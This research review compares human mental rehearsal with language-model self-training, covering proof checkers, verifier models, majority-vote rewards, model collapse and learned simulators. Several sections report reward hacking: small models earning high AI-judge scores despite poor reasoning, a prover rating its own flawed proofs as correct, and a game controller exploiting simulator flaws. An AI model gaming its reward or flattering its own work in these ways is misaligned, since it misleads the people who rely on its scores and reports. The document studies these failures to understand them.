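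*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. AlphaProof first learned from about 300,000 individual steps in human-written proofs. A language model then translated about a million human-written problems into about 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof practised proving or disproving. Inaccurate translations did no harm at this stage, because they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could practise on.

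AlphaProof's results on unseen problems improved steadily throughout this training, without the rise and fall that He and colleagues found with self-generated rewards. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems. For the hardest problems, it trained on variants of each problem. On two sets of competition problems, this raised success rates by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. Zuo and colleagues' test-time training also adapts a model to the test, but it rewards the model's most common answers, whereas AlphaProof learns from proofs that Lean has accepted.

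General-purpose models can now use the same checker effectively without special training. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes Lean proofs and revises them in response to the checker's messages. This resembles self-critique, except that a proof must pass the checker to be accepted. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition. Generating the attempts took 86% of the running time and checking them only 9%, which gives a practical sense of how much easier checking can be. The article also cites Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), whose AI agent resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine, but at greater cost on the hardest.

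Ordinary text can also provide a check. He et al. describe methods in which a model reasons about how a passage continues and earns a reward for predicting the actual next word. Another method rewards a model if it can reconstruct the original input from its own output, like checking a translation by translating it back. Nobody has to label the text, but it is mainly evidence of what people write, so if a passage gives the wrong date for a battle, the model earns a reward for predicting that date.

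### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Checking final answers doesn't work either, because many proofs have no final answer and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a language model to grade proofs.

They collected 17,503 competition problems, used an earlier model to write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The grading model, or verifier, learned from this reward:

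reward = 1 − difference between its score and the mathematician's score

The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that did not exist. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used these grades to train a second model to judge whether the criticisms were justified. When the second model's judgement was added to the verifier's reward, the average quality rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the second model supplied both this part of the reward and the rating, so the verifier may partly have learned to write criticisms that this model rates highly, rather than more accurate ones.

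The verifier then provided rewards for a model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The dart players in the imagery experiments were similarly generous to themselves. To encourage honest assessments, the researchers used this reward for replies in the right format:

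reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the self-criticism

If a proof deserves 0 and the model grades it 0, the reply can earn up to 0.24. If the model gives the same proof a perfect score, the reply earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment can earn the full 1.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic checks replaced human grading. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and further checks decided whether the flaws it had found were real. Proofs with no confirmed flaws counted as correct, and the system set aside unclear cases. The researchers found that these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every check missed a flaw, the next round of training would treat the flawed proof as correct. The system still used standards that came from mathematicians, but by then its own models supplied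 most of its evidence about new proofs.

Self-verification seems to have helped the finished model. On 31 difficult Olympiad problems, its proofs improved as it revised them over up to eight attempts, and the proofs it rated highest were better than its average ones. But both results are based on scores from the researchers' own verifier, which would not reveal errors that the model and the verifier share.

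The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect a very large search as well as good self-assessment.

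### How few known answers are enough

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, tested whether a few problems with known answers could make self-generated rewards more reliable. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with an average accuracy of 19.0% on six mathematics tests. These are the averages after training:

| Problems with answers | Problems without answers | Training method | Accuracy |
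|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | Best self-generated reward | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Known answers only | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Simple mixture with majority voting | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | Known answers only | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | Known answers only | 45.5% |

Training on 1,000 problems with known answers worked better than training on 45,000 problems without them. Simply mixing the two kinds of problems improved results by at most 0.6 points over using the 1,000 alone, and with majority voting it did not improve them at all.

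TraPO gained more by choosing which majority answers to train on. For each problem with a known answer, it records how the share of correct attempts changes during training. For the other problems, it records how the share of attempts that agree with the majority changes. It then trains mainly on the unchecked problems whose curves are shaped like the average curve for the checked ones. This test is indirect, because a model can become more consistent about a wrong answer in much the same way as it becomes more accurate. Still, the problems whose curves matched best had much more accurate answers than those whose curves matched worst.

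At its best, TraPO matches training on all 45,000 known answers while using about 9% of them. It scored lower on two of the mathematics tests, so the paper's summary is wrong to say it did better on every test. Most of the improvement came from the known answers. Training on the first 4,000 alone produced 91% of the improvement that all 45,000 did, and the 12,000 unchecked problems added another 2.5 points.

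In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which answers are most worth obtaining. When they trained three Qwen3 models with majority voting, performance rose and then collapsed. Training remained stable when they left out the problems the majority got wrong, so wrong votes seem to have been the main cause.

Correcting some of those wrong votes did not always help. In a comparison of several ways to spend a limited number of known answers, training still collapsed when the researchers chose problems at random. The most effective choice was to correct the votes that would distort the update most. They measured this distortion as the distance between the advantages calculated from the known answer and those calculated from the vote:

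distortion = √(sum of squared differences between the two sets of advantages)

In the earlier example, five of the eight attempts gave the wrong answer, 12, and three gave the right answer, 15. Scoring them against the known answer, then dividing by the spread of rewards, gives the right attempts an advantage of 1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Scoring them by the vote reverses the sign of every advantage, so the distortion is 5.66. If the other three attempts had also been wrong, the known answer would give every attempt an advantage of zero, and the distortion would be 2.83. By this measure, a known answer is twice as useful when the model occasionally solves the problem as when it never does.

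Calculating the distortion requires knowing the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to estimate the distortion. One predicts whether a vote is right, and the other estimates how valuable a correction would be. Their method keeps the votes rated likely to be right, obtains answers for the remaining problems where a correction would be most valuable, and discards the rest. With known answers for 20% of the problems, it did better than majority voting in both mathematics and logic, and its results were much closer to those of training with every answer.

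### Mixed training and mixed practice

Most of these comparisons change the total number of problems as well as the share with answers. In the grasping experiments, people made the same total number of attempts but imagined some of them. One TraPO comparison comes closer to that design because all but one of its models trained on 2,000 problems. The other trained on 1,000. The unchecked problems came from subjects other than mathematics.

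| Training | Mathematics tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 problems with answers | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| 1,000 with answers, 1,000 without, TraPO | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| 1,000 with answers, 1,000 without, simple majority voting | 35.2% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 with answers only | 39.4% | 52.1% |

With TraPO, leaving half of the problems unchecked lowered the model's score by less than a percentage point. Similarly, people who imagined half or more of their grasping attempts ended up about as fast as those who performed them all. With simple majority voting instead of TraPO, however, the model did worse than if it had never seen the unchecked problems. The closest motor result is the tentative finding that a small group of dart throwers seemed to aim worse after switching from real throws to imagery.

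The difference is probably that the outside evidence corrects different things. A real putt improves the golfer's forward model, which then predicts the results of later imagined putts more accurately. In a simple mixture, a known answer improves the language model's response to one problem, and its votes on other problems improve only if that learning carries over. TraPO and the method of Wang and colleagues also use known answers to decide which votes to trust, which is closer to correcting the golfer's forward model.

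The prediction from mixed practice is therefore partly right. A small share of outside evidence can work nearly as well as checking everything, but adding it at random does not reliably prevent a collapse. Motor research gives no reason to expect the choice of checked attempts to matter so much, because the experiments described earlier varied how many attempts were real rather than which ones.

### Training on generated text

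A model can also deteriorate without a reward to exploit if it learns to imitate text written by other models. Researchers call this model collapse, although some also use the term for the failures of self-generated rewards. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text.

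A simple calculation shows how errors can build up. Suppose each model only estimates an average from a fixed number of values, then generates the same number of new values around its estimate. The table gives the expected squared error, with the first model's error set to 1 and the spread of the values held constant.

| Data for each new model | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
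| Only the previous model's output | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% new real data, 90% previous model's output | 1 | 4.62 | 5.26 |
| All real and generated data so far | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the first row, each model inherits the previous model's error and adds a new one of the same size. In the second row, the real data shrink the inherited error by 10%, and so the squared error by 19%, before the model adds its new error. In the third row, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so it adds 1/10², or 0.01, to the squared error.

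Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made this argument in reply to the early work on model collapse. They proved that, for a simple kind of model, errors stay bounded if generated data accumulate alongside the original data, and found the same pattern in experiments with language models. Still, the error in the table never falls below 1. Keeping the original data can keep later models from getting much worse, but nothing about imitating unfiltered output would make them better than the first.

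Using outside evidence to select which of its own outputs a model trains on can improve the model. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, had a small Qwen model write code to free storage space on a simulated computer network and kept only the attempts that succeeded. Each training round combined 4,500 of the model's own examples with 500 from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website.

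In one series of models, each trained on all the data collected up to that point, the average space gained per test run rose from 5.2 to 18.1 gigabytes after the first round. Most later versions gained between 20 and 22 gigabytes, and the thirteenth gained 25.6. Improvements were large at first, then small and uneven, which resembles a plateau, and there was no lasting collapse. But every round used both human-written text and the outside test, so the experiment cannot show which of them kept training stable.

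### What outside checks miss

An outside check can be accurate and still test the wrong thing. Absolute Zero, for example, needs programs that always give the same output, and it checks for this by running each program twice. A program that flips a virtual coin passes this test half the time, and the model may then have to predict a random result. Software tests have the same weakness because they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

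Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem. So inaccurate translations were harmless during AlphaProof's training, but they would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the original theorem was true.

If the outside check covers only some problems, a model may still exploit a weaker judge on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models learned to earn high scores from an AI judge despite poor reasoning. Adding verifiable rewards usually prevented this, but it sometimes persisted where there were no known answers. The researchers told the models to explain their reasoning fully and gave no reward for programs shorter than four lines. In some runs, every attempt then earned zero and the model collapsed anyway.

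Many tasks cannot be checked cheaply. Yang, Fu and colleagues give the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks in which an agent's choices may have delayed consequences. People can judge some of this work, but not as fast as models produce it, and for the most difficult tasks even experts may need a model's help to find the errors. Developers can train an AI judge on human assessments, as DeepSeek did for proofs. However, Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that a model and its judge can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stops improving or declines. Developers need new assessments from outside the training process to notice this, but they wanted an AI judge because such assessments are expensive.

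## Where the comparison fails

Mental practice and self-training both lack outside feedback, but they differ in several ways, each of which weakens some of the predictions that imagery research suggests for language models. One difference is that self-training produces real output, such as a written proof, while a golfer doing mental practice only imagines the putt.

### A written answer and an imagined putt

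An imagined movement may differ from the one the person would really make. Aronowitz and Lombrozo's *Learning through Simulation* cites a 2009 experiment by Walsh and Rosenbaum on connecting a line to an ellipse. People who imagined the movement tended to aim for the ellipse's apex, while those who drew the line tended to take a shorter path.

A person who rehearses mentally only imagines performing, but a language model practises by writing the same kind of text it later writes for users. Without external feedback, it lacks only a judgement of how good that text is, and in some tasks the rules provide that judgement. Aronowitz and Lombrozo give the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of learning through simulation, but the rules of Go are exact, so every simulated game has a real winner.

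This difference weakens the prediction from imagined typing that self-critique will miss slips in carrying out a step, because a written slip stays on the page, where the model can reread it. It affects the prediction about shared errors less, since a model may make the same misjudgement every time it reads the page.

Developers can also store a model's answers and decide later which ones to check, whereas a golfer has no way to find out where an imagined ball would have stopped. This may be why it matters so much which attempts developers check when they train language models.

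### One attempt or thousands

People imagine one attempt at a time, but a training program can draw dozens or hundreds of answers to the same question and compare them. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Any single answer is probably wrong, but the right answer will be the most common one in a set of 64 more than 99% of the time. Aronowitz and Lombrozo make a similar point about simulation in general, arguing that randomness is a drawback for someone who relies on a single simulation but reveals over many runs how uncertain the underlying model is.

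Self-training can therefore produce larger gains than imagery research suggests. The model in this example could go from 40% to nearly 100% on the question without any outside information. It would still be using skill it already had, but a single attempt shows only part of that skill.

Comparing attempts removes random errors but not consistent ones, so it does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Similarly, imagining a thousand more throws would probably not have shown the dart throwers who wore darkened glasses that their aim was consistently off.

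### Questions that reasoning can settle

Two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, hold water at the same level. If someone tilts both at the same rate, the wide glass spills first. Aronowitz and Lombrozo report that people often get this wrong, but often get it right if they close their eyes and imagine tilting the glasses in their hands.

Geometry gives the same answer. For a glass that is at least half full, the tilt at which water reaches the rim is:

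tan(angle) = 2 × height of the empty part / width of the glass

A half-full glass that is as wide as it is tall starts to spill when tilted 45°, while a half-full glass of the same height and half the width starts to spill at about 63°. Anyone can work out these angles from the shape of the glass and the fact that still water stays level. They can't work out how far a ball will roll on a particular green in the same way, because someone has to measure the friction of the grass.

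Mathematics problems are like the glasses example, because the question usually contains everything needed to answer it. The golfer in the putting example needed a real ball to remove the last of the error, but a model that makes an algebra mistake could, in principle, correct it by reasoning alone. When self-training levels off in mathematics, the limit is how well the model reasons and judges, and a better method might raise it. The case for a firm ceiling is stronger for questions about the world, such as whether a new drug works.

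### Why people might level off where models collapse

No imagery experiment described here found a collapse, but long training runs on self-generated rewards often ended in one. One possible reason is that people keep moving between sessions. A golfer who practises mentally still walks, reaches and picks things up, and these movements may keep the forward model roughly accurate. Another possible reason is that no known process in the brain works like a reinforcement learning update, which adjusts a whole network to raise one score.

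Both explanations are hypotheses, and there is some evidence against a simple version of the first. When researchers gave a language model the answers to randomly chosen problems, its training still collapsed, so occasional outside corrections are not always enough. Alternatively, the imagery experiments may have had too little variety to cause a collapse, since models trained on small sets of problems did not collapse either.

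To test the first explanation, researchers could use a skill that people never practise in daily life, such as reaching for a target while the cursor moves at 30° to the hand. Once everyone had learned it, one group would imagine these reaches every day for several weeks. A second group would also make ten real reaches a day, and a third would do neither, to show how much people forget. Because every test is also real practice, each person would take only one, some after a week and others later. If real movement prevents a collapse, the people who only imagined reaching should eventually do worse than those who did nothing.

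The same experiment could test the effect of optimizing a single score if researchers paid half of each imagery group more for reporting more accurate imagined reaches. Giving some people one target and others many would test whether variety matters. Both hypotheses would look doubtful if performance merely levelled off even among people who were paid, imagined many targets and made no real reaches.

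### Confidence, motivation and attention

Mental practice may also help people for reasons unrelated to judging their own attempts. It may make them more confident, or lead them to try harder or pay attention to the right things. In the golf research, imagining misses seemed to hurt performance by reducing confidence, which is some evidence for this.

Frank and Schack describe a putting study that used eye-tracking to measure the "quiet eye", the final steady gaze before the stroke. It lasted longest in people who had combined imagined and real putts, and it tended to be longer in people with a better-organised memory of the putt. Frank and Schack suggest that the player is planning the movement during this time. According to Hurst and Boe, one theory predicts that imagery organises a movement in memory faster than physical practice does, because people imagining it don't have to divide their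 attention between planning and sensation.

A reward loop has no clear counterpart to confidence or attention. A language model does not approach the next question more nervously after a run of low rewards. If confidence and attention produce part of the benefit of mental practice, less of that benefit comes from comparing intended with predicted results. This especially weakens the prediction of early gains, because greater confidence could improve someone's putting within a day without teaching them anything about the stroke.

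### Practising inside a learned simulator

Some AI systems resemble imagery more closely than language models do, because they have a separate forward model. In 1990, Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, in which an agent learns from both real experience and experience generated by its own model of its surroundings. Lombrozo cites this work as an example of learning through simulation. Suppose a Dyna agent has walked from a hall to a kitchen, and another time started in the kitchen and found food. By simulating the first walk again, it can learn that the kitchen door is worth taking, even though it has never gone all the way from the hall to the food.

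Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside such a simulation. The task, from a version of the video game *Doom*, was to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. From 10,000 games of random play, one network learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. A search program then repeatedly tried variations of a very small controller in the predicted game and favoured those that survived longest.

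In early experiments, the controller found ways to move so that the monsters never fired, or so that fireballs vanished as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game, so the researchers made the predictions more random by raising a setting called temperature, which made flaws harder to exploit. The table shows the average number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100 (about a minute).

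| Temperature | Imagined game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller with the best imagined score did no better in the real game than random play, which lasted 210 steps. It had trained at the lowest temperature, where the simulated monsters never fired whatever the player did, so it didn't need to find a trick to get a near-perfect score.

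At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived for about 31 seconds in the real game, well above the 750 steps that count as solving it, after practicing without any real attempts. But Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing controllers in the real game. Anyone with only the imagined scores would have chosen 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber also expect harder tasks to require repeated returns to the real environment, because random play would never reach the situations that a skilled player meets.

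The simulator did not have to be right about everything, since the controller learned to dodge even though the simulator could not keep track of how many monsters there were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a model's error by its effect on planning instead of by how well the model fits the data. Similarly, a golfer who only putts from three metres can be badly wrong about 30-metre putts without harm.

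These simulators combine a separate forward model, which people have, with an optimiser that maximises one score, which language-model training has. They fail much as self-generated rewards do, with a high internal score and poor real performance. Language models are therefore probably not prone to collapse because they lack a separate forward model, and the optimiser is a more likely cause. However, the controller could read the simulator's internal state, which made flaws easier to find, and people have no such access to their own forward models.

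### From video games to robots

Later systems, including the Dreamer series, improved on this design. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that Dreamer learns to infer its current situation from real observations and to predict that situation without them. When it imagines, only the prediction runs. This resembles the emulator with a gain of zero, because imagined practice alone cannot correct the simulator. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) credits Dreamer's advance partly to its treatment of uncertainty and its use of past events. By 2021, the second version had reached human-level performance on a set of Atari games, according to *Dream to Explore* (2021).

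Imagined situations can help correct a simulator if a real outcome is also available. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a method called Hallucinated Replay. Suppose an agent predicts that one move will take it to a red room and a second to the exit, but the moves really take it to a blue room and then a kitchen. An ordinary method corrects only predictions that start from real places. Hallucinated Replay also trains the simulator to predict that the second move leads from the imagined red room to the kitchen, so that later predictions can be right even after an earlier one was wrong. In some environments, this works better than comparable methods trained on the same data. This result qualifies the claim that imagery cannot improve a forward model, although the correction still comes from a real event.

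A recent robot result seems to conflict with the finding that people who cannot make a movement do not learn it by imagining it, but the robot's "imagination" contained information from outside its own experience. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that performed 22 new behaviours after training on generated videos. The only recordings of a person controlling the robot came from one task, picking up an object and putting it down, in one setting. However, the model that generated the videos could already produce moving scenes from a still image before the developers adapted it to the robot. The survey also warns that a confident but mistaken update can reach the physical robot unchecked.

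Other researchers have tried to model mental practice itself. *Embodied mental imagery in cognitive robots* (Di Nuovo, Marocco and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies in which neural networks gave a robot a form of motor imagery based on its sense of its body's position. In one design from this line of work, a second network used what a humanoid robot had already learned to generate imaginary examples, and the robot's controller then trained on them. *Improving Robot Dual-System Motor Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Meta-Control* (2020) also connects imagined experience in robots with mental practice in people. It mentions a method that trains on imagined experience only when the agent is very uncertain about the value of its possible actions.

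These robots show that a machine can improve by using internally generated movements. They are weaker evidence that the comparison with people is correct, because their designers built the theory of imagery into them. For example, even if a robot needs a good forward model to benefit from imagery, people may not.

### What thinking can add

Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that they should avoid a certain car park on Wednesdays, yet still drive there because they have not put the two facts together. In this example, adapted from Lombrozo, the conclusion cannot guide the person's driving until they draw it.

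Thinking can also expose errors. In a study that Lombrozo cites, thought experiments about moving objects brought out conflicting intuitions in many people. Some of these intuitions fit Newton's laws, and others fit the older idea that a moving object carries an "impetus". Afterwards, people were less likely to accept the impetus answers. In another study, people evaluated arguments they had made earlier without knowing the arguments were their own. They rejected about two-thirds of the invalid arguments and a smaller share of the valid ones.

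Sharpening alone only makes an answer the model already favours more likely, but reasoning can change which answer it favours. Lombrozo describes research suggesting that step-by-step reasoning helps when a model's training text links neighbouring facts but not distant ones. For example, a model that has seen A connected with B, and B with C, can get from A to C by writing down B.

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time when it answers a question immediately and 70% of the time when it first writes out the steps. A vote over immediate answers could easily reinforce a mistake, but a vote over worked answers would reinforce the right answer. If developers then trained the model to give that answer immediately, it would improve by learning from its own reasoning, without any new evidence.

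Neither reasoning nor sharpening can supply a missing fact. Aronowitz and Lombrozo point out that a golfer who expects balls to land further left than they do can discover this bias only by comparing an imagined swing with a real one.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of learning. Researchers could teach a model invented facts, such as that Mara's sister is Ines and that Ines lives in Tor, a made-up town. Training on its own reasoning might teach the model where Mara's sister lives, but could not teach it Ines's age. If the model became more certain of a particular age, the training would have sharpened its guess without adding knowledge.

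### A simpler explanation

We may not need research on mental rehearsal to explain the limits of self-training. Any score that only approximates what people want will contain errors, and a system that searches hard enough for high scores will find them. Dodgson and colleagues use the usual term, reward hacking, for behaviour that earns a high score but fails at the real goal. Yang, Fu and colleagues add that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

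Real consequences do not remove the problem entirely. Dodgson and colleagues argue that their system has no substitute goal to exploit, because it keeps only behaviour that really frees storage space. But free space is an imperfect score for someone who wants a working computer network, and some runs could end because the agent had damaged the simulated network beyond use.

The popular version of this explanation, that pushing any imperfect score must eventually do harm, is too strong. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of several attempts, and each score is the attempt's real quality plus a random error. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero:

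expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, then on average half of a high score's distance above the mean reflects real quality. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt from a larger pool widens the gap between score and quality, but quality keeps rising. The result changes if one attempt in a thousand exploits a flaw that earns it the highest score, although its quality is only average. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen attempt, in standard deviations above average.

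| Attempts compared | Random errors only | Random errors and a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Someone who imagines sixty putts a day may never come across the rare flaw, but a program that draws thousands of answers almost certainly will. This is another reason people might level off where models collapse, although training a language model is more complicated than picking the single best answer.

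The imperfect-score explanation accounts for the early gains, when they stop, and why a better judge helps. It also allows for a collapse, which the imagery experiments gave no reason to expect. The motor findings are useful illustrations of these effects but do little to help predict them.

### Predictions that need the motor evidence

The motor findings are more useful for predicting which skills will improve. Knowing that a score is imperfect doesn't show which skills it misjudges, but mental practice helps most when the hard part is knowing what comes next. If the motor finding carries over, training on self-generated rewards should improve a model's choice of steps more than its accuracy in carrying them out. Researchers could test this by grading the plan and the calculations in each solution separately, before and after training.

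A second prediction is that self-training can produce learning that does not show up in performance at first. The piano players caught up after one session at a real keyboard. By analogy, a model that has trained on its own votes should learn unusually fast once it gets an answer key.

Sharpening may make a model slower to learn from an answer key, whereas the motor analogy suggests that self-training would make it faster. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem when all the attempts agree. To test this, researchers could take two copies of a model with the same accuracy, only one of which had trained on self-generated rewards, and train both on the same new problems with known answers. If the self-trained copy learned faster, that would support the motor analogy, since the imperfect-score explanation doesn't predict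 which copy would learn faster.
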